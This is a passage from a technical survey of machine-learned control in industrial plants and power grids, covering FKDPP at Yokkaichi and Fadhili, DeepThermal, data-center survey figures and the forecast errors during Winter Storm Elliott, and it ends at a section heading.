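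The difference could be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that the column used 10 tons of steam an hour, 4 of them to hold the level. A 40% cut in those 4 tons would save 1.6 tons, or 16% of the column's steam. If all 10 tons counted as steam for holding the level, the same cut would save 4 tons, or 40%. Yokogawa has not published the actual amounts.

A substantial saving is plausible. A person who returns to a valve every 15 minutes has to allow for what may happen in between, and running extra steam is a simple way to do that. One of the operators said that the controller can work both valves at once, which a human can't. With closer coordination, the column could replace some of the steam with waste heat, which is free.

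Manual control was a fair baseline in one respect, because the plant had really run that way. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from reinforcement learning. The project produced a dynamic simulator of the column, which the plant's earlier attempts at automation may have lacked, and MPC built on that simulator might have saved as much. The comparison also sets one period against another. ENEOS could have avoided this weakness by alternating between the controller and the operators, as Luo and colleagues did with their two controllers.

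There is no known independent measurement of the saving. The ministry that subsidized the trial may have a report with figures, but the companies' announcements don't cite one. The research firm IoT Analytics searched public sources to check the 2023 claim to be first in the world, but that claim is about novelty rather than the size of the saving. In November 2025 FKDPP won a Vaaler Award for innovation in the chemical industry. The award is judged by a panel of engineers from operating and engineering companies, which Yokogawa (2025) stresses was independent. The award suggests that experienced people find the work credible, but it isn't an independent measurement of steam use.

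### Acid gas at Fadhili

Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, uses FKDPP at its Fadhili gas plant on a process with a more serious hazard. Natural gas often comes out of the ground with carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulfide, called acid gases because they form acids in water. Hydrogen sulfide is poisonous. At high concentrations it can kill within minutes and deadens the sense of smell, so people can't rely on its rotten-egg odor as a warning.

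An acid gas removal unit washes these gases out with a solution of amines, compounds that bind to them. The raw gas rises through one column while the amine solution flows down, and clean gas leaves at the top. The loaded solution goes to a second column, where steam heats it and drives the acid gases off. Pumps then return the solution to the first column.

Circulating more solution and using more steam make the gas cleaner and the process more expensive. An unsure operator will therefore tend to use too much of both, and a controller that saves money will do it by reducing that margin. If it cuts too much, hydrogen sulfide stays in the treated gas and flows into pipelines and equipment that may not be built for it. A bad setting would not by itself release gas into the air, since that takes a leak or an open vent. But the stream leaving the second column is concentrated acid gas, and if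 a controller upset the pressure there, preventing a release would depend on interlocks and a separate safety instrumented system.

If the second column gets too little steam, the amine solution returns only partly cleaned and absorbs less on its next pass, so the effect shows up later and in a different vessel.

*Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*, the companies' October 2025 announcement as carried by Gas Processing News, describes several coordinated FKDPP agents that directly control the unit. Yokogawa has not published how many agents there are or how they coordinate. These details matter more here than they did for the two valves on the butadiene column. If one agent reduces the flow of amine while another reduces the steam, the two changes together could let hydrogen sulfide through, even though each might be safe alone.

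Yokogawa trained the agents and evaluated their reliability in a simulator of the plant. It then introduced them in three phases, adding sections of the unit until the agents controlled the core of the process. An error in an early phase could affect only one section, much as the Chinese data center at first put only four cooling units per room at risk. The announcement doesn't mention an advisory period like the six months at Yokkaichi, though there may have been one.

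FKDPP's agents learned in a high-fidelity simulator, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*. The simulator is a predefined model, although the article describes FKDPP as working "without predefined models" and adapting to scenarios outside its training. The algorithm doesn't use the simulator's equations, and the survey of industrial machine learning calls the related vinyl acetate method model-free in this sense. But the agents still depend on the simulator's accuracy, as Meta's policy does.

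The agents run through CENTUM VP, Yokogawa's DCS. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* reports that this was done to provide access to the plant's existing safety functions. Engineer Live adds that the interlocks stayed fully intact. Neither account makes clear which of these functions are in the DCS and which are in separate hardware.

### The initial results, a year later

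According to the October 2025 announcement, the plant used 10–15% less amine and steam and around 5% less electric power, ran more steadily and needed far fewer manual interventions. These were initial results, and a detailed evaluation was under way.

The announcement doesn't define the baseline or the length of the comparison, and "amine usage" could mean the flow around the loop or the amount that the plant has to replace. If it means the flow, the amine and steam figures probably reflect the same saving, because most of the steam is used to heat the solution. The most important missing number is the hydrogen sulfide left in the treated gas. Without it, readers can't tell whether the agents found a better way to run the unit or saved steam by letting hydrogen sulfide rise toward the permitted limit, which uses up a safety margin.

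The evaluation does not seem to have produced public figures since. In November 2026, Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) still repeated the 2025 numbers and called them preliminary. Le Fil IA is a French news site whose AI agents write and publish articles without human review. At the end of November, MEED's *Industrial AI drives a new era of value realisation* (2026) described Aramco's AI agents in general as acting autonomously within guardrails that keep a human in the loop. At Fadhili, the agents command the process directly and nobody approves each action, so the human in the loop must be someone who supervises and can intervene.

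Yokogawa has meanwhile turned the technology from a custom project into a product. Its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of CENTUM with AI functions as standard, on sale from November 19, 2026. According to Le Fil IA, the AI control function uses FKDPP and runs as a block inside the same controller that executes the PID loops, where operators can watch it on their usual screens. The buyer evaluates the trained model before putting it into service. At Yokkaichi, Yokogawa's engineers and the plant's staff did this evaluation together in weekly meetings over more than a year. A plant that buys the standard function will have to decide for itself how many months to review the AI's recommendations before letting it control valves.

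## Other industrial installations and how common they are

At Yokkaichi, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations for about six months before it took over the valves. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a learned model that recommends boiler settings at four coal-fired power stations in China, but operators there apply the settings themselves. The team developed the model at JD Technology, part of the Chinese online retailer JD.com. Zhan later led the work on the Chinese server halls.

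### Coal boilers

A coal-fired unit grinds coal to powder and blows it into a furnace with air, through 20 to 48 openings. The heat makes steam for a turbine. Too little air leaves some of the coal unburned in the ash, while surplus air carries heat up the chimney. Most modern units already have a combustion efficiency of 90–94%, which leaves little to gain, but they burn huge amounts of coal. Zhan and colleagues estimate that improving efficiency by half a percent at a 600-megawatt unit would save over 4,000 tons of coal a year.

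DeepThermal covers about 100 control variables, such as valve and baffle positions, which the team merged into 30–50 actions. It condenses readings from more than 800 sensors into 100–170 values. One or two years of operation, sampled every 20–30 seconds, gave one to two million records. The team left out older records because the equipment had since changed.

The reward is 80% combustion efficiency and 20% reduction in nitrogen oxides, which are air pollutants. Limits on load, furnace pressure and temperature enter as costs, so that each violation adds a penalty. If Q₁ is the expected total of future rewards, Q₂ the expected total of penalties and l the most that Q₂ may be, training looks for the policy that maximizes

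Q₁ − λ·(Q₂ − l)

and raises λ for as long as Q₂ exceeds l. In effect, λ is a price on violations that training adjusts by itself. In the server halls, the engineers fixed that price beforehand. But l limits an expected total. A policy that keeps the furnace pressure well within its range almost all the time could exceed it badly once and still satisfy the formula. In advisory mode an operator can refuse that one recommendation, provided that it looks wrong on the screen.

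Like most plant records, these contain few unusual settings. The team therefore trained a simulator on them and let the policy practice there as well. To limit the damage from the simulator's own errors, the training program adds small random noise to each simulated state and action, and discards the step if the prediction changes a lot. It then estimates how common such a step is in the real records and divides the reward for a rare one by

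1 + κ·(threshold − density)

When κ is 5, as in the team's benchmark tests, a step that falls 0.2 below the density threshold earns half its reward.

The noise test would miss the failure Luo and colleagues found in their early chiller networks. A simulator that ignores the action makes the same prediction however much noise the program adds to the action, so the test would rate it as reliable. The density estimate would still discourage rare settings, but it would not help the policy choose among common ones.

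### Efficiency gains over an hour

In the control room, DeepThermal shows each setting's current value above the recommended one, in red or yellow if the two are far apart. Zhan and colleagues believe it was the first use of offline RL on a real-world mission-critical control task, which is true if recommending settings counts as use.

They published test results for two of the four stations:

| Station | Load | Largest rise in combustion efficiency |
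| --- | --- | --- |
| Nanning | 270 MW | 0.52 points |
| Nanning | 290 MW | 0.31 points |
| Nanning | 310 MW | 0.48 points |
| Langfang | 200 MW | 0.65 points |
| Langfang | 250 MW | 0.56 points |
| Langfang | 300 MW | 0.51 points |

Most of the tests lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The figures compare the best efficiency reached with the efficiency at the start, which favors the system. If a boiler's efficiency varied randomly by 0.2 points in either direction, the best reading in an hour would average nearly 0.2 points above the first, even with no change in control.

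There was also no comparison period in which operators gave the boiler the same attention without the recommendations. Operators who spend an hour adjusting dozens of settings might well find an improvement on their own.

Other readings are consistent with the efficiency figures. In the test with the largest gain, the exhaust gas temperature fell from 136.7°C to 128.1°C, and in another test the carbon left in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%. Both changes are signs of better combustion, but plants commonly calculate efficiency from readings like these, so they may not be independent evidence.

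A gain of a few tenths of a point is plausible. The annual coal saving assumes that the gain lasts through changes of load, weather and coal quality, and tests of an hour or two are too short to show that. Zhan and colleagues report that tests at all four stations went well and that industry experts approved the projects on completion. All of these results come from the developers.

### Refineries, water works and suppliers' catalogs

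Most suppliers of industrial control systems already sell some form of AI, according to *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a working group that included staff of ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric. This is good evidence of what plants can buy but not of what they run, and it doesn't show whether the products control equipment or only give advice.

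The label "AI" is particularly uninformative in refineries, which are established users of MPC. A supplier that replaces a linear model with a neural network could advertise the change as AI whether it modestly upgraded an existing controller or gave the controller authority over equipment that people used to run. Similarly, a model that predicts the right chemical dose at a water-treatment works might command the dosing pump or only inform the person who sets it. A site counts as a confirmed installation only if its owner or a paper states what the model sets and whether anyone approves it. ENEOS has stated both for its butadiene column. Suppliers' general statements about refineries and water works lack these details, so they give no basis for a count in either industry.

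The briefing is mainly about where AI should not be used. It rules out autonomous control by generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, wherever a failure would have grave consequences, and says a person should make the final decision there. It is less restrictive about other machine learning because that can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. This is true of a trained network whose weights no longer change, but BCOOLER retrained its networks every day and chose one action in twenty partly at random. A deterministic controller can also be wrong, and it will repeat the error whenever it receives the same input.

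Some figures are available for data centers. *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), a survey by Uptime Institute, a company that advises and certifies data centers, found that 37% of equipment and service vendors offered AI features and another 25% were developing them. Cooling optimization and energy management were the leading uses, at 40% each. The other 38% had no AI features and no plans for any, and gave low customer demand as one of their main reasons.

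### How few studies leave the simulator

Building heating and cooling is the best-studied field. Khabbazi and colleagues searched its literature up to 2025 and found 2,892 papers on model predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning (RL).

| Method | Field demonstrations | Other papers | Share in the field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPC | 90 | 2,148 | 4.0% |
| RL | 16 | 638 | 2.4% |

Two of the field papers tested both methods. The reviewers conclude that neither method has seen widespread adoption in industry.

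*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* cites a different review, in which "under a quarter" of studies of RL for building climate control had reached a real building. That share could be much higher than 2.4%, probably because the two reviews selected their papers differently. The same paper also counts 28 studies of data-center control, of which 18 used simulation alone and 5 reached physical hardware or a working facility. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the count would miss any hardware test that an abstract doesn't mention.

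In *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested controllers trained only on records. They ran every test in simulated buildings because deploying on site is difficult. Their best controllers used up to 12.1% less power than the baseline. They also found that training worked only if the records included some poor decisions, so they added random noise to produce such records. Operators of real chiller plants and server halls seldom make poor decisions on purpose, so simulation gave the researchers data that a plant would not.

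Reaching a real building doesn't guarantee a sound result either. Among 80 field papers on commercial buildings, Khabbazi and Kircher found only 34 in which the new controller ran the whole building. None of the other 46 explicitly allowed for heat flowing in from the neighboring rooms. For one controlled zone, with energy prices that change slowly, they show that

overestimate ÷ true saving = α₁₂ ÷ α₁₀

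where α₁₂ is how readily heat passes between the zone and the rest of the building, and α₁₀ how readily it passes between the zone and the outdoors. An interior room has no outside wall, so α₁₀ is zero and the whole of the apparent saving is fictitious.

These reviews count papers rather than installations. Their totals include a trial that ended after a week. A search of peer-reviewed papers would miss Meta's airflow controller, which the company described on its website, and a commercial product could run in a hundred buildings without a paper about it. The reviews are therefore weak evidence of how many learned controllers are running today. They are better evidence that very little of the research has been tested with real sensors and in real weather.

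### What data-center operators would allow

Uptime Institute has asked data-center operators about AI every year since at least 2022, but it later changed the question. The earlier version asked whether they would "trust artificial intelligence to make operational decisions in a data center", assuming it had been adequately trained on historical data. The open-source software news site FOSS Force (2024) reports that 76% said yes in 2022, 64% in 2023 and 58% in 2024. Uptime Institute reported that 42% said no in 2024, up 18 points in two years.

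In the newer version, respondents choose from a list the tasks, if any, for which they would allow AI to make operational decisions, with the same assumption about training. The 2026 results come from *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), an online survey of owners and operators conducted in April and May.

| Task | 2025 (630 respondents) | 2026 (613 respondents) |
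| --- | --- | --- |
| Analyzing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Configuration changes to equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of the tasks | 6% | 9% |

The 58% and 31% figures come from different questions, so they don't show that trust fell. Someone who would let AI sort alarms but not control a chiller could have answered yes to the old question. If only 9% chose "none" in 2026, about 91% would allow AI to do at least one task, and by that measure trust has risen sharply since 2024. The 31% is the relevant figure for learned controllers, and there is no comparable figure from before 2025.

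The fall from 35% to 31% could be chance with samples of this size. It is also not entirely clear what the 31% agreed to, because the chart of results describes the task only as controlling equipment, while the accompanying text adds that the AI would work "within pre-defined ranges". An operator might well accept a controller that can change a water temperature by two degrees but refuse one without limits.

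Respondents may not have had such a controller in mind. The survey didn't specify a type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues suspect that many answers reflect what people have read about consumer chatbots. When the older figures fell, Uptime's chief technology officer, Chris Brown, also attributed the drop to operators learning that AI wasn't ready, and he was talking about generative AI. A neural network that sets fan speeds has different weaknesses from a chatbot, so distrust of chatbots is a poor measure of operators' experience with these controllers.

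The 31% figure comes from a hypothetical question about permission, so it does not measure the share of data centers where a model sets the cooling. Donnellan and colleagues write that few organizations have any experience with AI made for data centers.

### The incident record

The published accounts of the installations described so far report no case in which a learned controller damaged equipment or stopped a process, but they do report lesser failures, such as the times when BCOOLER exceeded its limits.

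These accounts describe nothing worse, but that is weak evidence of safety because most of them come from companies that built or bought the systems. Donnellan and colleagues observe that organizations with experience of AI in data centers are slow to share their results, including successes, because they fear giving away a competitive advantage. A company that had a failure to report would also have to consider its reputation.

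An incident could also become public without anyone recognizing that a learned controller caused it. When Uptime asked 85 operators for the main cause of their latest serious outage, 56% named power. The other categories include cooling, networks, IT systems and fire, but not control software. If a model slowed the fans too much and a data hall overheated, the operator would presumably choose cooling. With an advisory system such as DeepThermal, a person makes every control change, and an investigator might reasonably blame that person.

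*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* describes a hypothetical case in which software coordinating customers who both use and produce electricity disrupts the grid. The working group wrote it as an illustration for discussions with regulators, but it could be mistaken for a real event because it includes a root-cause analysis by an incident response team.

Even if every incident were reported, there are too few installations for a clean record to be strong evidence of safety. Suppose that 20 learned controllers had each run for two years without a serious incident. At 95% confidence, that record would be consistent with a rate as high as one incident per controller every 13 years. If only one incident in four became public, the absence of reported incidents would be consistent with about one every three years. The owner of an office building might accept either rate. At a gas plant like Fadhili,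 where the process contains hydrogen sulfide, even one wrong action in 13 years would be tolerable only if the interlocks and the safety instrumented system could be relied on to stop it.

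## Machine-learned forecasts in power-grid dispatch

Machine-learning models used in power-grid dispatch predict how much electricity customers will use, or how much wind and solar farms will produce. The grid operator's software then schedules the other power stations to supply the rest, so a forecast can change the output of hundreds of stations without the model directly controlling any of them. Some experimental systems choose grid actions themselves, but forecasting is the older and more common use of models fitted to data.

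### How a forecast reaches a power station

A grid stores very little of the electricity it carries, so generation has to match demand second by second. When demand exceeds generation, the generators slow slightly and the grid's frequency drops below its normal value (60 hertz in North America). Automatic controls correct small differences within seconds, but only by drawing on plants and batteries that are already connected and have spare capacity.

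A large steam plant can take many hours to start, so someone has to decide a day ahead which plants will run. Engineers call this unit commitment. In Texas, the owners commit most plants themselves. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, can order more plants to start if its forecasts show that the owners have committed too few. On the day itself, ERCOT's dispatch program sets the output of the running plants about every five minutes.

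Both stages depend on a forecast of net demand, which is customers' demand minus wind and solar output. The dispatch program acts on this forecast without requiring anyone to approve it. If the forecast for the next five minutes rises by 50 MW, the program raises the output target of the cheapest plant with spare capacity, and that plant's control system opens a fuel or steam valve.

### Dispatch as an optimization

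In its simplest form, the dispatch program looks for the plant outputs p that minimize

Σ cᵢ·pᵢ

subject to

Σ pᵢ = D − W − S

mᵢ ≤ pᵢ ≤ Mᵢ for every plant i

−Fₗ ≤ fₗ ≤ Fₗ for every power line l

Here cᵢ is the cost of a megawatt-hour from plant i, and mᵢ and Mᵢ are the least and most it can generate. D, W and S are the forecasts of demand, wind and solar output. The flow fₗ on a line depends on where the plants and customers are, and Fₗ is the most the line can carry. Real programs also limit how fast each plant can change its output.

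The forecasts enter through an equality, so the program treats them as certain. If they are wrong, it finds the cheapest way to meet the wrong demand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small grid has three plants:

| Plant | Capacity | Cost per megawatt-hour | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 500 MW | $20 | Running |
| B | 400 MW | $40 | Running |
| C | 300 MW | $90 | Off, needs six hours to start |

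The forecast is 1,000 MW of demand and 200 MW of wind, which leaves a net demand of 800 MW. The program sets plant A to 500 MW and plant B to 300 MW. If net demand turns out to be 850 MW, B makes up the difference and the error does little harm. If it is 950 MW, A and B reach their combined limit of 900 MW, and the grid is 50 MW short while plant C, which has a capacity of 300 MW, sits idle. With a correct forecast the day before, C would have been started in time.

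Other wrong inputs also pass through the dispatch program. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review of possible uses, traces most anomalies in the operator's real-time prices to erroneous data supplied to the program. ERCOT's rule-based checks could miss some of them for more than six months, and it was developing a machine-learning detector.

### ERCOT's forecasts

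ERCOT forecasts demand mainly with models its staff developed using a vendor's software, and keeps two vendors' models as backup. ERCOT (2023) described this arrangement in its review of a December 2022 winter storm but didn't specify the models' mathematical form, so they may or may not count as machine learning. Distribution shift can affect them either way, because demand models generally learn from records of past demand.

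ERCOT describes two of its newer tools as machine learning. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, such as Bitcoin mines and some data centers, which can cut their use when prices rise. Both tools update every hour and make forecasts for two hours, a day and a week ahead. Staff see the results on an internal web platform for analyzing market problems. ERCOT doesn't describe any automatic link from these tools to the dispatch program, so the results probably serve more as advice to staff than as direct inputs like the forecasts in the equation above.

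The first tool is important because a battery with no charge can't act as reserve. During the 2022 storm, batteries provided up to 88% of the reserve that ERCOT uses to raise generation from moment to moment.

Each tool averages the predictions of seven models. If each model has a standard error of σ, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the standard error of an average of n models is

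σ·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If σ is 1.5%, seven models with unrelated errors would have a combined error of about 0.6%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the combined error would be about 1.4%, hardly better than one model alone.

ERCOT hasn't published the correlation, but it is likely to be high. Six of the seven methods usually build their predictions from decision trees, which sort past cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and all seven presumably learn from similar records. A tree predicts an average of past values, so neither one tree nor an average of many can predict a value higher than any in the training data. This may be one reason ERCOT adds a separate neural network for some extreme weather.

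### Reserves and a 6% miss

Because the dispatch equation has no term for doubt, operators allow for error by holding reserve.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an operator forecasts a demand of 60 GW with a standard error of 1.5%, or 0.9 GW, and holds three standard errors, or 2.7 GW, in reserve. If the errors were normally distributed, demand would exceed the forecast by more than the reserve in about 0.13% of hours, or 12 hours a year.

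Then an unprecedented cold spell arrives, and demand is 6% above the forecast. The miss is 3.6 GW, so the operator is still 0.9 GW short after using all the reserve. Under the same normal distribution, a miss this large would occur in about one hour in 32,000, or less than once in three years. But the 1.5% describes the model's errors on ordinary days, so it is of little use for estimating the odds on a day unlike any in the records.

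The reserve also has to cover plant failures. If the cold disables 2 GW of generation in the same hour, the shortfall is 2.9 GW.

A probabilistic forecast gives a range of outcomes that can widen or narrow with conditions. If it had raised the standard error for that morning to 3%, the same three-standard-error rule would have required 5.4 GW of reserve, enough to cover the 3.6 GW miss and another 1.8 GW of failures. This works only if the model's range widens in unfamiliar conditions, and a model fitted mostly to mild days may give a narrow range around the wrong value.

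Once a year, ERCOT calculates how much reserve it needs, and it acknowledges that the figure could at times be too low. It lists forecasting this need as a possible future use of machine learning.

The usual accuracy measure can also hide large errors on the days when the reserve matters most. Grid operators commonly report mean absolute percentage error, the average percentage miss regardless of direction. A model that is off by 1% on 364 days and by 10% on one day has an average error of only 1.02%. Silverstein, a critic quoted by S&P Global, called the measure "wholly inappropriate" because the large misses are the ones that matter.

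### A holiday counted twice

Winter Storm Elliott crossed much of the United States from December 21 to 26, 2022. On December 22, the cold front reached the major Texas cities several hours earlier than forecast, and temperatures fell further than expected. The next morning, ERCOT's demand reached 74,100 MW, then a winter record for the Texas grid operator.

ERCOT had recently updated its forecasting software, and the new version handled holidays differently. As a result, the in-house models subtracted the usual holiday drop in demand twice. Staff saw that the forecasts for December 23 and 24 were obviously too low and switched to the vendors' models, which also turned out to be too low.

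The errors varied considerably from day to day. The forecast made on December 23 for 8 a.m. the next day was 64,614 MW, 1.5% below the actual demand of 65,570 MW. For the same hour on Christmas Day, the day-ahead forecast was 4.3% too low and the forecast made five days ahead was 21% too low.

ERCOT blames the software update for most of the discrepancy. The double-counted holiday explains the error in the in-house models, but the vendors' models didn't double-count it and their forecasts were also too low. ERCOT attributes the vendors' error to their models' lack of sophistication. Poor weather forecasts probably contributed to both errors, and a second model that helps when the first has a bug doesn't help when both receive the same wrong temperature.

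Before the worst of the cold, ERCOT's meteorologists warned that the normal wind and solar forecasts might be too high. ERCOT's special forecast that allowed for ice was only slightly lower than the usual middle estimate, so staff switched to what ERCOT calls the 80th percentile forecast, a cautious estimate that actual output should usually exceed.

For wind, the cautious forecast was too low, while the usual one would have been slightly too high during the evening peak on December 22. For solar, even the cautious forecast was too high that day because of cloud, though by less than the usual one. The average errors were:

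| Forecast | During the storm, December 22–25 | Whole of December 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wind, day ahead | 5.07% | 3.6% |
| Wind, one hour ahead | 2.83% | 1.9% |
| Solar, day ahead | 2.72% | 3.23% |
| Solar, one hour ahead | 2.55% | 2.53% |

These are probably percentages of installed capacity, since a percentage of actual output would be meaningless for solar at night. An error of 5% of capacity can be a large share of output when the wind is weak. For example, if a grid had 40 GW of wind turbines producing only 10 GW, the error would be 2 GW, or a fifth of output.

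The remaining protections worked in Texas. On the morning of December 23, the running plants couldn't raise their output as fast as ERCOT expected demand to rise, so it called on up to 3,222 MW of reserve from plants that were off but could start quickly. Large flexible loads cut their use from 1,530 MW to 130 MW. ERCOT's main measure of operating reserve never fell below 4,052 MW. ERCOT would have declared the first level of emergency at 2,300 MW.

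Too much caution can also be expensive. The day-ahead price of power for the morning of December 24 reached $2,539 per megawatt-hour, but the real-time price that day never rose above about $155.

### Forecasts east of Texas

Operators in the eastern half of the country made larger errors and had less backup. FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, examined eight operators' forecasts of peak demand on December 23 and 24 in their joint *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). The forecasts were made one to four days ahead, and only eight of the 64 were too high. The average error was 11.25% for December 23 and 8.51% for December 24, while many of the operators normally aim for about 3% or less. *Power Magazine*, citing the inquiry's presentation, reports that one operator's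 day-ahead forecast for December 23 was as much as 11.6% too low.

PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, forecast demand of about 127,000 MW for December 23, but demand reached about 136,000 MW. The American Public Power Association took these figures from PJM's review. The forecast was too low by about 6.6% of actual demand. From December 1 to 23, PJM's error exceeded its 3% target on only one day, presumably December 23.

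PJM's forecast for the next morning was even further off. Early on December 23, PJM expected demand of 119,745 MW at 8 a.m. on the 24th. According to figures presented by Sotkiewicz, that was 8.62% too low, which implies an error of about 11,300 MW.

Inaccurate weather forecasts caused part of the error. In PJM's territory, the temperature fell 29°F in 12 hours on December 23, according to Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm*. But when some operators later reran their models with corrected temperatures, the predictions were still wrong. This is the best evidence that the models had incorrectly predicted how customers would respond to the cold.

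Many of the models had no days like this one in their training data. Most operators trained their models on three years of demand, which would include only three Christmases. One operator's temperatures fell three standard deviations below its normal December lows, and it had no records of demand in such cold. Most operators also expected the holiday to reduce demand, but it didn't fall as usual, so even a model that applied the holiday reduction only once could have predicted too little demand.

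Electric heating makes extrapolating from milder days particularly risky. In severe cold, homes with heat pumps also need electric resistance heating, and FERC and NERC write that hourly demand can be up to four times as high at −10°F as at 32°F. Suppose a home uses 3 kW at 32°F, and a model has learned from mild days that each colder degree adds 0.05 kW. The model would predict 5.1 kW at −10°F, but the home might use 12 kW.

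Chattanooga, Tennessee, fell only to 7°F, so the full effect wouldn't have applied there. But the temperature had been 49°F before the front arrived, and after such a rapid drop, heaters run continuously instead of switching on and off at different times in different houses.

Some operators adjusted the forecasts by hand. Two of them, in Kentucky and South Carolina, added a margin for possible error and had the lowest average errors for December 24. Nearly every forecast was too low that day, so the comparison favors a margin that always raises the forecast. On an ordinary day, the same margin would put unnecessary plants into service.

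### Why the power ran short

Generator failures contributed much more to the shortage than forecast errors did. At the worst moment, failures had removed 90,500 MW of generating capacity from the eastern grid, or 13% of what operators had expected to have for the winter. At PJM, unplanned outages grew by nearly 33,000 MW in the 24 hours to 8 a.m. on December 24, almost three times the error in its day-ahead demand forecast for that hour.

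The two causes are partly connected. Many gas-fired plants hadn't arranged fuel in advance, and by the time operators told them to run, there was no gas to buy. A higher demand forecast might have led operators to commit some of those plants earlier, while gas was still available. The forecast could therefore have contributed to part of the loss that the inquiry counts as generator outages. FERC and NERC don't estimate how much.

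Operators also relied on buying power from one another, but the storm covered so large an area that many were short at once. PJM sent power to its southern neighbors until it had to cut most exports to protect its own supply. It asked customers to use less electricity and sought up to 1,500 MW of reserve from operators in the Northeast. PJM had counted on reserve plants whose owners had reported them as available, but in many cases it didn't learn that they couldn't run until it needed them.

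PJM never had to disconnect customers, but several operators in the Southeast did. Operators use controlled load shedding, often rotating the outages among customers, as a last resort because a continued shortage could lower the frequency until generators disconnect to avoid damage and the whole grid collapses. The southeastern operators cut a total of more than 5,400 MW at different times, the largest controlled load shedding in the history of the eastern grid. The eastern grid's one-minute average frequency fell as low as 59.936 hertz, and the inquiry team was concerned that one more large failure could have made the grid unstable.

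Load shedding can work even when every forecast has failed, because the operator only needs to see the shortage and disconnect enough demand. But unlike stopping the pump on an overfull tank, it can harm people. During a winter storm in Texas in February 2021, ERCOT ordered cuts of 20,000 MW. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and estimates of the deaths connected with the outages range from over 200 to over 800.

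PJM has also tested machine learning for planning emergency power cuts. During a 2022 windstorm with 16 simultaneous transmission outages, it ordered a utility to disconnect customers in advance to prevent cascading failures. PJM's tools were designed for one failure at a time. *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that calculates how much demand to cut and uses a clustering algorithm to suggest which local lines to disconnect. The tests succeeded, but PJM staff concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan before sending it to a utility.

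### What operators changed

ERCOT decided to buy a new external demand forecast and more weather models, and to develop demand models for extreme cold. It also planned to test software upgrades on holidays and other unusual days, which would probably have caught the double-counted holiday. It is harder to predict how much the cold-weather models will help, because they will have to learn from the same cold days that were too few to train the old models.

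FERC and NERC recommended that, several days before extreme cold, operators consider a wider range of outcomes for demand, plant failures, fuel, transmission and the needs of neighboring grids. Short-term planning usually starts from one expected outcome and adjusts for the loss of one or two plants. That method is poorly suited to a storm in which hundreds of plants fail for the same reason.

PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations* (2024) reports progress on 30 recommendations from its review. PJM's Operating Committee recommended high weekly reserve targets for winter because the calculation now included data from the storm, according to RTO Insider's *Winter Storm Elliott*. The targets therefore reflect the conditions during Elliott, but not the possibility of a worse storm. PJM has emphasized better communication with generators and more accountability for their reporting and testing,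 which fits the larger role generator failures played.

### Demand that reacts to price

Like storms, the pandemic caused distribution shift. In PJM's territory, weekday peak demand fell by an average of 10.4% from March to May 2020 as workplaces closed. Walter and colleagues write that a model's performance can also decline gradually, which can make it hard to tell when to retrain it or switch to a backup.

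Keeping a model accurate takes staff as well as data. A volunteer team at PJM tested XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors. The team found that it predicted power exchange with some neighboring grids exceptionally well. PJM planned to put the model into service but ended the project because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain it.

Data centers are now changing demand as well. Some make demand harder to forecast in a way that homes mostly don't, because they respond to the price that the dispatch program produces. During the 2022 storm, most of the roughly 20 large flexible sites in Texas cut their use when prices rose above about $70–110 per megawatt-hour.

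Publishing a forecast of flexible demand can make the forecast wrong. Suppose a model predicts that flexible sites will use 1,500 MW in the evening, and the operator's published forecast leads other buyers to expect a shortage. The price rises to $120, most of the sites switch off, and their demand falls more than 1,000 MW below the forecast. A model trained on evenings with low prices would have little basis for predicting this drop.

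ERCOT lists forecasting how demand responds to price as another possible use of machine learning. Past responses may be a poor guide to new sites. A Bitcoin mine loses little by stopping when electricity costs more than the coins it produces, while a data center that trains AI models may keep running at a much higher price because the computing is worth more to its owner. A model that treats the two as the same kind of flexible load may predict a cut in demand that doesn't happen, on evenings when the operator has the least reserve to cover the difference.

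## Learned control of voltage, topology and emergency action on the grid

There is no public evidence that any transmission operator has given a learned controller standing authority to act on its high-voltage grid without a person's approval. Researchers have trained controllers, mostly in simulators, to hold voltage, switch lines to relieve overloads, and disconnect customers in an emergency. One voltage controller has run in a Chinese control room, and a Chinese utility reports that a learned system has switched real lines on a local grid.

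| Task | What the controller changes | Time to act | Furthest documented use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voltage | Generator set points, capacitors, transformer taps | Usually minutes | Prototype in a control room in Jiangsu |
| Topology | Which lines connect to which | Usually minutes | Commands to equipment on a county's distribution grid |
| Emergency | Customers' supply, generator brakes | Seconds or less | Simulation |

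### Grid Mind and the voltage task

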